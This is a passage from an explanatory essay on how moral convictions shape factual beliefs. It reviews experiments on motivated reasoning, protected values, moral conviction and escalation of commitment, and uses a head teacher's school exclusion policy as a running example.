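Suppose a reader thinks that 70 per cent of unjust punishments fail to deter crime, compared with 40 per cent of just ones. She is undecided about whether the death penalty is just, so she puts the probability that it fails to deter at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.55. The essay then raises her probability that the death penalty is unjust to 0.7. Her estimate that it fails to deter should now be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.61. This change is reasonable even though she has read nothing about deterrence, but we could still ask where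 she got the 70 and 40 per cent.

An experiment can rule out this explanation if a reasonable person would learn nothing from it. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) first found the number that each participant thought was as likely to be too high as too low for a political fact. He then showed them a message saying either that the true number was higher or that it was lower, and asked whether they thought the source was truthful.

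Suppose a woman thinks the number of crimes in a city is equally likely to be above or below 500. A truthful source would say "lower" if the number is below 500, and a lying source would say "lower" if it is above 500. She can't learn from the message whether the source is truthful, however strong her political views are and wherever she got them. But if she wants to believe that crime is low, she may trust a source that says "lower" more than one that says "higher". Thaler found this kind of reasoning about immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws.

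This is good evidence that people bend facts towards conclusions they find attractive. But their reasons were political, and may or may not have included a moral rule. A woman whose party is in office, for example, could want to believe that crime is low for that reason.

In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) asked people directly about their moral values to test whether values change beliefs. They ran a preregistered online experiment in January 2020 with 1,500 Americans in four main groups, and used two of the groups for this test. In one group, 385 people first said how far they agreed with six moral statements, such as "It is wrong to eat animals", and then judged how likely six related factual claims were to be true, such as that animals feel less pain than humans. The 375 people in the other group judged only the factual claims. The other topics were migration,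 gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage.

Neither group received new information or a new moral argument, so any difference in their answers to the factual questions would be because one group had just been thinking about values. The averages below follow from the researchers' published estimates. Higher numbers mean more belief in claims that support left-wing values.

| Average belief, from 1 to 5 | Left | Right | Gap |
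|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked about values first | 3.59 | 3.32 | 0.27 |
| Asked about values first | 3.67 | 3.20 | 0.47 |

Thinking about values widened the gap between left and right by 0.2 points. That is large compared with the original gap, but only a fifth of one step on the scale. Given the number of people in the experiment, the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.07 to 0.33 points.

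Two of the preregistered predictions failed. Beliefs did not clearly shift in the sample as a whole, and the effect was no larger on the topics that divided people most. Barron and colleagues had also predicted that the gap between left and right would widen, but they had not specified in advance the calculation they used to show it. The result was similar when they compared Democrats with Republicans, or Hillary Clinton voters with Donald Trump voters. The data on party and vote were collected separately from the experiment, so the questions about values are less likely to have influenced how people described their politics.

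The comparison also doesn't show that people moved towards their own values. The second group had not stated any values, so the researchers sorted people by politics instead. A left-wing opponent of abortion would count as moving in the expected direction if her factual beliefs became more like those of other left-wing people, even if that took them further from her own moral view. Barron and colleagues suspect that conformity with a political camp explains the result. A person who has just called meat-eating wrong may also want her next answers to look consistent.

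The researchers used the other two groups to test whether money affects beliefs. In three of the four main groups, people could divide $3 between themselves and a charity on each of six topics, and the researchers carried out one of these decisions. One of the three groups knew about the donations while answering, so its members had a reason to persuade themselves that the cause was weak. People in the fourth group made no donations, but knew that someone else would see their answers before deciding what to give, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Neither incentive changed what people said they believed, but the sums were small and many people gave away less than a dollar. Thinking about values also did not noticeably change how much people gave.

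### Torture and hiring

The people in these experiments had not seen a moral rule put into practice. In *Tortured beliefs*, Daniel Ames and Alice Lee (2015) came closer to the head teacher's situation by asking Americans to interpret the results of an interrogation. Participants read about American agents who had foiled an al-Qaeda plot. Some of the information came from torture and some did not, and the story left it unclear how much each kind had helped.

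People who already supported torture were twice as likely as opponents to consider the coerced information more important, according to Columbia Business School's *American Torture Supporters Are Often Biased to Believe Torture Works* (2015). People who gave torture more of the credit were also more willing to cite the episode as a success to justify future torture, even though the result was ambiguous.

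Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence of moral coherence, but it supports only half of the idea. The other half predicts that people who think torture is wrong would play down the coerced information. Ames and Lee found no bias among them in either direction. The supporters may not have been adjusting the facts to fit a moral view either. If Houck and colleagues are right that opinions about torture depend heavily on whether people think it works, many supporters already expected it to produce good information. They could then reasonably interpret an unclear case that way, just as the head could reasonably blame her staff before her rule.

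A second study makes this explanation less convincing. When al-Qaeda was torturing an American soldier, support for torture no longer predicted how valuable people thought the coerced information was. If supporters believed that pain makes captives talk, they should have expected it to work on Americans too. They may have thought that American soldiers are better trained to resist interrogation, but they may also have wanted to believe that torture works only when their own side uses it.

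Moral commitment to gender equality is more common on the left. *Moral commitment to gender equality increases (mis)perceptions of gender bias in hiring* (Xiao, Marie and Strickland, 2024) reports seven experiments with 3,579 people. As PsyPost's *Misreading the data* describes, people with a stronger commitment to gender equality were more likely to trust rigorous studies that found bias against women, and more likely to infer such bias when the evidence pointed the other way.

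The greater trust in rigorous studies is not a mistake, and it may even be a benefit of moral commitment if other people dismiss good evidence too quickly. Committed people may also have started out thinking that discrimination is common, which would give them a reason to trust a study that finds it. But if a study finds the opposite, a committed person can only reasonably doubt it or think it an exception. She can't reasonably say that it shows bias against women. The head would make the same kind of mistake if she took a year with more fights as proof that exclusion was working.

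By reading selectively, someone who is sure that hiring bias always favours men, or that it never does, can find real studies that support her view. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed more than 70 experiments in which researchers sent employers applications from invented men and women. Some of the experiments had found discrimination against women and others against men. Being a woman was more of an advantage, or less of a disadvantage, in occupations where more of the workers were women.

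Xiao and colleagues compared people who already differed in how committed they were, so it is hard to know whether the misreading was caused by commitment itself or by something that tends to go with it, such as years of reading about discrimination. To find out, researchers would need to change people's commitment first, as Liu and Ditto did with their essays, and then show them a study to interpret.

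### Finding someone to blame

People can also protect a moral view by changing what they believe about who caused a bad result. In a 1992 experiment by Mark Alicke, people read about a young man who was in a traffic accident while hurrying home. Although his reason for hurrying made no difference to how the accident happened, they considered him more responsible for causing it if he wanted to hide cocaine from his parents than if he wanted to hide their anniversary present.

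Liu and colleagues treat this as another form of moral coherence, since people prefer bad outcomes to come from bad people. They also describe a study in which students who believed a classmate had cheated on an exam expressed more belief in free will than students who had not heard of any cheating. Believing this seems to have affected their view of people in general, presumably because it is easier to blame someone who acted freely.

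The head might do something similar with the 40 fights. If some of the boys who fight have parents who are rude to her staff and never come to meetings, and she already dislikes these parents, she may easily believe that they are the main cause of the fighting. That belief protects her rule, because nobody could expect a school policy to make up for bad homes. The belief may be true, but her dislike of the parents is not evidence for it.

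People sometimes change the moral rule rather than their view of the facts. Ringel and colleagues describe a study by Uhlmann and others (2009) in which people chose whether to sacrifice one man to save a hundred. In one version, the man was Black and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was white and the hundred were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice the white man. Those who spared the Black man said that killing a person is never justified, but liberals who sacrificed the white man rejected that principle.

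Conservatives were more even-handed than liberals about the orchestras but less even-handed about war. They forgave unintended civilian deaths more readily when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did, while the nationality of the forces made no difference to liberals. In both cases, people who sounded as if they were applying a firm rule were partly choosing the rule to suit the conclusion they preferred. If the head lets off the governor's son because "every case is different", and the next day excludes another boy because "rules are rules", she may not be following a rule-based ethic as strictly as she thinks.

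Some people also think that moral considerations can justify a belief the evidence does not support. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports this finding from three studies. For example, a man may think he owes it to a friend accused of a crime to believe she is innocent. The head might feel the same duty towards staff who have spent two years enforcing her policy. If she does, she may not be very embarrassed to hear that loyalty has affected her judgement.

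### A small model of coherence

In the coherence theories that Liu and colleagues draw on, people adjust their beliefs to one another until the whole set fits together as well as possible. A small model shows how this could lead the head to reject her own log. Let R stand for "the rule is right", W for "the rule works" and F for "the figures are sound". Each is +1 if she accepts the claim and −1 if she rejects it. Then

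coherence = mR + 3RW − 3WF + 2F

The number m measures how strongly she feels that exclusion is right, regardless of its results. The term 3RW adds 3 if she thinks the rule is both right and effective, or neither, and subtracts 3 if she thinks it is only one of these. The term −3WF subtracts 3 if she believes both that the rule works and that the disappointing figures are sound. The last term gives the log some credibility independent of her other beliefs. The weights are invented, like those in the dissonance ratio.

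Four of the eight possible sets of beliefs score below zero for every value of m shown here. The table gives the other four.

| What the head believes | Score if m = 1 | Score if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right, rule works, figures wrong | 5 | 7 |
| Rule right, rule doesn't work, figures sound | 3 | 5 |
| Rule right, rule works, figures sound | 3 | 5 |
| Rule wrong, rule doesn't work, figures sound | 7 | 5 |

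The best fit is to drop the rule and accept the figures when m is 1, but to keep the rule, believe that it works and reject the figures when m is 3. The two positions tie at 6 when m is 2. If her moral feeling rises from just below 2 to just above it, all three of her beliefs switch, although the log has not changed.

In moral coherence, how strongly the head feels that exclusion is just determines whether she trusts the deputy's count. The calculation with Bayes' rule did not include the strength of that feeling.

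In the model, saying that exclusion is right but doesn't work is never the head's best position when the link between what is right and what works has a weight of 3. It breaks that link, so it always scores 2 points less than rejecting the figures. If the link's weight is 1 and m is still 3, accepting that a just rule has failed to reduce fighting scores 7, rejecting the figures scores 5, and dropping the rule scores 3. A head with this weaker link can feel just as strongly about justice and still believe her log. Kant's householder could likewise admit that telling the truth had led to his friend's death.

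Better evidence also helps. If inspectors confirm the log, raising its weight from 2 to 4, rejecting it is not the best fit at any value of m. With the original link of 3, she should drop the rule if m is below 3. If m is above 3, she should keep the rule and accept the figures, but she would be torn over whether exclusion works, because both answers score the same.

Researchers have built fuller networks of this kind from people's actual beliefs. *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (2021) describes a study that surveyed 979 people in three waves about the safety of genetically modified food and childhood vaccines, related moral concerns, what they thought other people believed, and how comfortable they felt. In the second wave, the researchers gave randomly chosen groups scientific facts together with different moral or social messages. Surveying the same people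 repeatedly lets researchers track each person's beliefs over time, so they don't have to guess afterwards which belief was easiest to change.

The small model can show how the head might get stuck, though not how she becomes more certain that her rule is right, because it has only yes-or-no beliefs. Suppose m, the strength of her moral feeling, was 3 when the first figures came in, and she decided that the log was wrong. Over the years m falls to 1. Her present beliefs now score 5, while dropping the rule, accepting the figures and admitting that the rule doesn't work would score 7. But if she reconsiders one belief at a time, every change lowers her score. Accepting only the figures lowers it to 3, giving up only the rule lowers it to −3, and admitting only that the rule doesn't work lowers it to −7. To reach 7, she would have to change all three beliefs at once. Her successor, who arrives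 with no view on any of them and feels no more strongly than she now does, can adopt the beliefs that score 7 from the start.

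## What sets a moral conviction apart from other strong opinions?

In the coherence model, how strongly the head teacher felt that exclusion was right determined whether she gave up her rule or her trust in the log. Psychologists measure something very similar called moral conviction. A person has a moral conviction when she experiences an attitude as a matter of fundamental right and wrong.

Festinger expected the thought least resistant to change to give way first, and there are reasons to think a moral conviction would give way last. Novak and Skitka (2025) explain in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* that people tend to see their moral convictions as facts that hold everywhere, about as open to doubt as 2 + 2 = 4. People also tend to feel that they would no longer be themselves if they gave up their moral beliefs. Some people refuse on principle to weigh a moral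 value against anything else, and many think a moral reason can entitle someone to believe more than the evidence supports.

### Two questions about right and wrong

Linda Skitka and her colleagues usually measure moral conviction by asking respondents how far their position on an issue is "connected to your beliefs about fundamental right and wrong", and how far it reflects their core moral beliefs. Respondents answer each question from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and their score is the average of the two. The researchers ask separately how important the issue is to respondents, how certain they are, and how strongly they are for or against.

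The head may be certain that the school should keep its long lunch break, and care a great deal about it, yet score 1 for moral conviction because she doesn't think a shorter break would be wrong. She might score 5 on exclusion and still have some doubts.

The researchers don't decide in advance which topics are moral. One person may want marijuana to be legal because she enjoys it, and another because most people around her now accept it. A third may think the state is wrong to forbid it, and only the third has a moral conviction. A moral conviction also doesn't have to be about a rule. Someone may hold a moral conviction that governments must do whatever saves the most lives, which commits her to judging policies by their results. A high score for moral conviction therefore doesn't show that a person will ignore outcomes.

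People who see an issue as moral usually also find it important and feel certain about it. To separate these factors, researchers check whether moral conviction still predicts what people do after controlling statistically for importance and certainty.

Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka tested whether moral conviction helps people resist group pressure in an experiment published in 2012. Students reported their views on torturing suspected terrorists, and how strongly they held those views as moral convictions, at least a day before coming to the laboratory. There they joined a discussion by computer, in which each student gave an opinion last, after learning that all the other supposed group members disagreed with it. Students with stronger moral convictions gave in less, even after the researchers allowed for other measures of attitude strength. This resistance may not extend to what people do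 outside a discussion. In an earlier study, Hornsey, Smith and Begg found that people with moral convictions intended to go further against a group's norm, but their behaviour didn't reflect this.

Moral conviction also seems to weaken the influence of authorities. People usually accept a decision they dislike more readily if the authority has treated them with respect and let them have their say. When they have a strong moral conviction about the issue, such as whether abortion should be legal, fair treatment makes little or no difference. If the governors consulted everyone politely and then voted to end exclusion, a head with a strong conviction might resent the decision as much as if they had consulted no one.

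The students in the torture experiment learned what other people thought, but not whether torture had ever produced useful information, so the experiment did not test how moral conviction affects people's response to results. A head who holds out against ten governors might still be persuaded by the results in her own log. Even so, two short questions about right and wrong, asked before the figures come in, would supply part of the advance measure of resistance that Festinger's principle needs.

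### Conscience or membership

Skitka and others had assumed that moral convictions withstand pressure because they express a person's own conscience. Other psychologists think that morality exists mainly to help groups cooperate, so a conviction should mostly show that someone is a good group member. If they are right, the head's conviction should weaken when the other strict heads drop the policy. But if it expresses her conscience, she could carry on without the allies that Festinger thought most believers need.

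Novak and Skitka tested this by asking people how much their attitude on an issue reflected their personal identity (with items such as "my true self") and their social identity (with items about reputation, belonging and their group's values). They then used both measures to predict moral conviction.

| Participants | Issues | Personal identity | Social identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 American students | Same-sex marriage, gun control, death penalty | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0 to 0.03 |
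| 364 American students | The same three | 0.47 to 0.63 | 0 to 0.07 |
| 150 Americans and 150 Indians | Fossil fuel taxes, oil drilling, plastic bans | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

Each figure shows how much higher conviction was on average, in standard deviations, when people scored one standard deviation higher on that kind of identity and the same on the other. On its own, social identity also correlated with conviction, at between 0.31 and 0.49. But people who gave social reasons usually gave personal ones too, and the personal ones accounted for nearly all of the link. The pattern was the same for people who see themselves mainly as members of groups, both among the American students and in India, though Novak and Skitka had thought it might differ.

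Personal identity matters less than it appears to in the table. It uniquely explained only 1 to 8 per cent of the variation in conviction, and importance and certainty predicted conviction at least as well. On average, people in the two student samples said their attitudes reflected either kind of identity only modestly. Some of the link may also come from the wording, because one of the personal identity items, "my internal guiding principles", is hard to tell apart from "core moral beliefs".

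The study also cannot show where a conviction came from. Novak and Skitka point out that children may absorb their group's norms and later experience them as their own conscience. Alternatively, the head could have first decided that exclusion was a matter of justice and then come to see that conviction as part of herself. Either way, if she now feels that it is part of her, she would lose more by giving it up than by admitting a mistake about fights, even if her reputation were unharmed.

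### Values that people refuse to trade

Moral conviction comes in degrees. A protected value, also called a sacred value, is one that its holder refuses to trade for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. To test for a protected value concerning fish species, researchers ask people whether causing the extinction of those species is unobjectionable, acceptable for a great enough benefit, or unacceptable however great the benefit. People who give the last answer have a protected value for those species.

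In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) argued that protected values are absolute rules about actions, and so are only loosely connected to consequences. In five studies, people who resisted trade-offs also tended, as the theory predicts, to pay less attention to quantity and to see the obligation as binding them personally, whatever other people did. They also tended to become angry at the idea of a trade-off, or to persuade themselves that none was necessary. Persuading oneself in this way resembles moral coherence, and the head would be doing it if she insisted that exclusion never harms a child's education.

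Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people with a protected value for forests, who say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. They are also more likely than other people to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

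The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues defined a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is forbidden. They studied how people react when someone proposes trading such a value away. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, participants who read proposals to exchange sacred values for money responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", which means doing something to reaffirm the value.

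Suppose a rich father offers to pay for a new library if the head overlooks his son's fight. She may be furious and apply the rule more strictly that week than she has all year. To her staff it would look as if the 40 fights had made her stricter, but she would be reacting only to the offer. To test whether bad results make people stricter, researchers have to make sure that nobody has insulted those people's values at the same time. A consultant who presents the figures by asking how many fights one child's education is worth may well be giving the head bad results and insulting her values at once.

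### How absolute is "never"?

People quite easily say that an act is never acceptable. Baron and Leshner read 50 students 13 situations, such as building a dam that threatens fish, electing a politician who has made racist comments, or dumping a factory's rubbish in a river. On average, 57 per cent of the students said a situation was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The figure ranged from 28 per cent for eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins to 90 per cent for dumping the rubbish.

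The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable. They could think of one for about half the values they had called absolute, but they changed only 10 per cent of their answers. Baron and Leshner stress that the values sometimes gave way, and they found in later experiments that people were less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely. But many students thought of an exception and still said "never", which is at least as striking. They may have thought the exception would never arise, or that a rule with a stated exception is too easy to abuse.

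A second group of 50 people answered online and could choose from a list of exceptions to a similar set of situations. They said they could imagine no acceptable case 38 per cent of the time. They considered saving a human life a good enough reason 30 per cent of the time, and economic benefits 11 per cent of the time.

Some people who say they would hold a view whatever the consequences may have misunderstood the question. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes a study which found that many opponents of genetically modified food would oppose it whatever the risks and benefits. Later studies found that most of these apparent absolutists had misunderstood the key question or could not give a valid answer to it. So when the head teacher says that no benefit could justify letting a pupil who fights stay in school, she may mean only that she can't think of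 one at the moment.

### Do people with protected values ignore consequences?

In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin tested with 74 students whether people who won't trade a value still care how much of it survives. In one of their three scenarios, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some other species downstream.

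Half of the students read that opening the dam would kill 2 species, then gave the largest number of extinctions they would accept to open it. The researchers divided this number by 20, so a student who would accept 10 extinctions scored 0.5 and one who would accept none scored 0. A low score looks like indifference to consequences, because a student who scored 0 would let 20 species die to avoid killing one. The other half answered yes or no to opening the dam if it would kill 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species, and their score was the highest loss they accepted. The scenarios about refugees and forests worked the same way.

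Students with more protected values for fish, forests and human lives scored lower in the half that had to name a number (a correlation of −0.57), but higher in the half that answered yes or no to a series of numbers (a correlation of 0.38).

Bartels and Medin think the questions led people to focus on different things. People asked to name a limit consider whether they should do any harm at all, while people given a series of numbers infer that some trade-off is normal and compare the losses. Bartels and Medin liken this to an heirloom that its owner is reluctant to sell at any price. If she does decide to sell it, the same respect for it may make her hold out for the best price.

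With about 37 people in each half, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.63, though the study found 0.38. Baron also pointed out that a student who says yes even to 18 extinctions may think that people must always act to save fish, whatever the numbers. Even if so, a protected value doesn't always make a person refuse to act.

Studies disagree about whether people with protected values are more reluctant to cause harm than to let it happen. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias*, found that they were especially reluctant to cause harm by acting. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that such values were more often associated with a duty to act. People with strong protected values also gave the same answers when the researchers described the same outcomes in different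 ways, whereas people with few such values did not. Bartels (2008) studied policies that do some harm to prevent more, and found that moral rules influenced approval when people judged one option alone, but that the total harm mattered instead when they judged both options side by side.

So the head's response depends largely on how someone presents the figures. If a governor asks how many fights would make her give up the rule, she may say that no number would. But if he shows her the fights and lost school places under each of two policies, she may care more about the difference than a colleague with no strong feelings about the children would.

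### A moral reason to believe

Besides affecting what she does about the evidence, the head's morality may affect what she thinks she is entitled to believe. In the first study in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, 839 American adults each read one of six stories in which a moral reason favored a belief that the evidence went against. In one, a teacher has a new pupil who behaves badly on his first day and whose older siblings were badly behaved, but she feels that she should see every pupil as having high potential.

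Participants first estimated what a perfectly detached AI would conclude from everything the character knew, then said what the character ought to believe. They also marked the range of beliefs the evidence could support.

| Hopeful belief | Most accurate estimate | What the character ought to believe | Participants who went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new pupil will behave well | 17% | 25% | 13% |
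| A husband will survive cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| A new marriage will last | 49% | 68% | 33% |
| A friend is innocent of a drug offence | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| A Black man approaching is not dangerous | 30% | 39% | 14% |
| A woman at a medical practice is a surgeon | 30% | 31% | 8% |
| All stories | 31% | 41% | 17% |

Just over half of the participants thought the character should be more hopeful than the most accurate estimate. Most of them recommended a belief within the range they thought the evidence allowed, but about a third of them, or 17 per cent of all participants, recommended one outside it. On average, participants also allowed the character an estimate of up to 54 per cent, but allowed the machine only 50 per cent on the same evidence. They made no similar allowance for pessimistic beliefs.

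Some of this hope might be practical, since a couple who expect their marriage to last may work harder at it. But believing that a man is innocent can't change whether he kept cocaine in his room, and participants still thought his friend should give him some benefit of the doubt.

A teacher who feels that she owes a boy her optimism can admit that the evidence is against him and go on hoping, without any sense of contradiction. Her case is a problem for an explanation based on dissonance, because she has no discomfort to reduce.

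It is hard to know how many believers are like this. In another survey, 78 per cent of people agreed with statements about the importance of basing their beliefs on reason and evidence, and people usually deny that bias has affected any particular judgement of their own. Participants were also advising fictional characters, mostly about a single person whom the character had a duty to think well of. A duty to believe that a policy works is stranger. The story about the new pupil also complicates the head's case, because if she owes every boy the belief that he will behave better tomorrow, she has a moral reason to doubt that she needs to exclude him.

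### Confidence and the wish not to know

A person who wants her beliefs to fit the evidence still has to notice when they don't. Researchers measure this ability with tasks unrelated to morality, in which people see two patches of dots, say which has more, and say how confident they are. Suppose a woman and a man each get 70 answers right out of 100, and each feels sure of 60 of those. She also feels sure of 5 of her 30 wrong answers, while he feels sure of 26 of his, so he is about as sure when he is wrong as when he is right. They judge the dots equally well, but only she has much insight into her own errors.

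Decety and colleagues review several studies that found that people with poor insight on such tasks are more dogmatic about politics. When these people have a moral conviction, they are also especially unlikely to consider what the rest of the population thinks. A study of Germans found that people's confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy on climate change than on other topics. In another experiment, dogmatic people were less willing to pay for information that would have helped with a simple visual task, particularly when they were unsure of the answer.

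These studies measured what people did, but many measured dogmatism rather than moral conviction. Someone can hold a conviction firmly and still have good insight into her own mistakes. Decety and colleagues say the connection between conviction and insight remains unclear. Strong convictions might reduce insight, poor insight might encourage rigid convictions, each might feed the other, or something else might cause both. They also leave open whether people avoid information more when it threatens a moral conviction.

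Confidence may more directly affect whether people look for evidence. French participants judged whether news headlines about democracy, social justice and ecology were true, and could then pay a small fee to find out. They were more likely to pay when they felt less sure. However, their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. A head teacher who feels sure that exclusion works may never ask to see the log, even if she isn't afraid of what it shows.

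The brain scans in the review offer weaker support. In one study, people read arguments against their political and other beliefs while being scanned. Those who were harder to persuade showed more activity in the amygdala, which responds to emotionally important things. Decety and colleagues suggest that avoiding information may help people resist such challenges. But these participants read the arguments, so the scans recorded a response to unwelcome information rather than avoidance of it.

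A similar problem affects the claim that people with sacred values don't weigh consequences. When Pakistani supporters of a jihadist group rated their willingness to fight and die for Islamist values, greater willingness went with less activity in a frontal region that researchers associate with deliberate reasoning. But in a study of people choosing between groups of protesters, stronger moral conviction went with more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which includes that region. A scan can show that a region was active, but researchers have to infer what the person was thinking. Asking people to choose between the extinction of 2 species and the extinction of 18 tests more directly whether they weigh consequences.

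### Rules as solutions

Some people seem to hold their moral beliefs more loosely without caring less about them. Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024), in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, call this outlook moral pragmatism and trace it to the American philosophers William James and John Dewey. On this view, a moral belief begins as a way to deal with a particular problem. If it keeps working, it becomes a habit. People then forget the conditions in which it worked and treat it as a universal truth. When it stops working, they have a reason to look for something else.

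In the first experiment, 200 people on a Chinese survey site read about birth control, polygamy and land reform. Half read general statements, for instance that monogamy is the only acceptable form of marriage. The other half read about solutions to particular problems, such as a country legalising polygamy after losing many of its men in a war. Those who agreed with what they had read then rated how far it applied to all times, situations and cultures. On a 7-point scale, the general statements scored 5.06, 5.20 and 4.79 on the three topics, and the solutions scored 4.00, 3.57 and 4.05.

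The comparison isn't fair, especially for polygamy. One group rated a rule against it and the other rated an emergency measure in favour of it, and hardly anyone would expect a measure for a country short of men to suit every country. The researchers also counted only people who agreed, so they compared 91 supporters of monogamy with 47 supporters of the wartime law, who may have been different sorts of people. Zhang and colleagues added a condition to their third experiment to deal with the mismatch. They also report that people who thought of morality as a way of solving problems were more tolerant of those who disagreed, and didn't behave less morally.

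The experiments were about disagreement, so they don't show how people react when a moral rule they adopted to solve a problem doesn't work. If a head teacher introduced exclusion to stop fights and the school's log shows that they continue, dissonance theory predicts that she will be more uncomfortable than a head who sees exclusion as a duty, because her reason for excluding pupils depended on the result. But she can also resolve that discomfort more easily, because she can try something else next term without betraying a principle.

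## How does a failing rule become harder to give up?

A head teacher who introduced exclusion purely to stop fights might start to say, after a bad year, that it was always a matter of justice. If she tells parents this and then asks the governors for more money to make the policy work, she will find the policy much harder to drop a year later. Psychologists have studied these steps separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

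### From results to principle

Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, tested whether people describe their beliefs as less testable when the facts go against them. In one experiment, 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read supposed scientific facts about it. According to Campbell and Friesen's Scientific American article, *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, people on both sides were more likely to call the issue a question of moral opinion when the facts contradicted their position, and more likely to say their opinion rested on facts when the facts supported it.

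Part of this shift may be reasonable. Suppose a woman supports a law for its good results, which she gives a weight of 6, and its fairness, which she gives a weight of 4. Fairness makes up 40 per cent of her case. If she then reads that the results are poor and cuts their weight to 2, fairness rises to 67 per cent of her case, though she cares about it no more than before. If she instead reads that the results are excellent and raises their weight to 10, fairness falls to 29 per cent. In both cases she has only updated her view of the results, though she would look as if she were switching between facts and morals to suit herself.

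But the participants were also saying what kind of question same-sex marriage is, and that shouldn't depend on how the evidence turns out. A person who would have treated a favourable study as relevant can't fairly dismiss an unfavourable one as irrelevant. The experiment can't show how many people did this, because it compared people who had read welcome facts with people who had read unwelcome ones, and some of the difference may come from the first group relying more on facts. Dividing participants by side and by version of the facts also left only about 44 people in each group.

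In another experiment, 117 religious people read either a neutral article or a passage claiming that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had removed society's need for God. According to Friesen's summary of the research, those who read the passage gave more weight to reasons nobody can test, such as that people need God to live a moral life, and less to archaeological or scientific evidence. Only the most religious participants reacted this way.

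The other two experiments tested whether people hold a belief more strongly when nobody can test it. In one, highly religious people who read that science could never test God's existence reported stronger beliefs than those who read that it might one day. This is a difference between two groups, so it does not show that anyone's belief intensified. In the other, 179 Americans rated President Barack Obama's performance, and the researchers reminded about half of them that anyone could check his record on matters such as job creation. The reminder shrank the gap between his supporters' and opponents' ratings by about 40 per cent.

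People can also accept that the question is factual but say that science cannot answer it. Munro (2011), in *Falling on deaf ears*, calls this the "scientific impotence" excuse. In his 2010 research, people who believed or disbelieved a stereotype linking homosexuality to mental illness read six short study summaries that either all supported it or all contradicted it. The summaries left out the studies' methods, so readers couldn't criticize them. When the studies contradicted their belief, people were more likely to say that scientific methods could not settle the question. They also became more doubtful that science could answer unrelated questions, such as whether spanking works or herbal supplements affect health.

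German researchers later found the same reaction in a larger experiment on back pain, with 901 people. Believers in acupuncture who read eight studies favouring massage scored 3.08 on a six-point scale of agreement that science can't settle which treatment is better. Believers who read studies favouring acupuncture scored 2.68. The middle of the scale is 3.5, so most of the disappointed believers probably still thought science could settle it. Scores were much higher when the studies conflicted, at 3.57 among believers and 3.76 among people with no opinion. The people with no opinion had no belief to protect, so mixed evidence is enough to make someone doubt that science can settle a question.

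The head teacher's evidence is mixed too. She may sincerely conclude that counting fights can't measure discipline. But if her doubt spreads to other evidence, as doubt did in Munro's research, she may also pay less attention to the attendance figures, the corridor cameras and what the inspectors say next.

Friesen suggests that whole political movements may make the same retreat. Opponents of Obama's health insurance law predicted that premiums would soar and that the number of uninsured people wouldn't fall. When the data suggested otherwise, the journalist Jonathan Chait observed that their objections were shifting from practical to philosophical. Campbell and Friesen think liberals did something similar over the 2007 increase in American troops in Iraq. These shifts could also reflect a change in who was speaking, though. The people who objected on principle may have done so from the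 start, and those with practical objections may have gone quiet.

According to The Psychologist, Friesen and colleagues speculate that many beliefs gradually lose the part that evidence can test. They see some value in this, since few people would want their belief that genocide is wrong to depend on the latest study. It would be less defensible for the head to use the forecast to persuade the governors, drop it when the figures come in, and bring it back as soon as the number of fights falls.

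### Putting in more

Someone who defends a failing policy may also spend more on it. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because it has gone badly and one is responsible for it. In the classic experiment, reported in 1976, the American psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students to imagine running a company's finances. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for development, while others learned that a previous finance officer had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two.

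Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment online with 400 people. The table shows how many millions of dollars participants put, on average, into the division that had received the first investment.

| First investment | Staw, 1976 | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, did badly | 13.07 | 8.41 |
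| Own choice, did well | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else's choice, did badly | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Someone else's choice, did well | 8.35 | 9.02 |

The students in Staw's experiment gave the most money to a division when they had chosen it and it had failed, but people in the replication gave the most when their chosen division had succeeded. Replication participants whose choice had failed gave it less than half of the new money, so they didn't escalate in the ordinary sense. They still gave about $1.4 million more than people who had inherited a failing division.

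Overall, responsibility still made a difference of about $2 million (*d* = 0.41), but it made at least as much difference after good results as after bad ones. If people were trying to justify a mistake, responsibility should have mattered more after bad results. A simpler explanation is that people who chose the consumer division presumably thought it was the better investment, and one set of results didn't completely change their minds. People who inherited the choice had no such opinion. The head and her successor differ in the same way.

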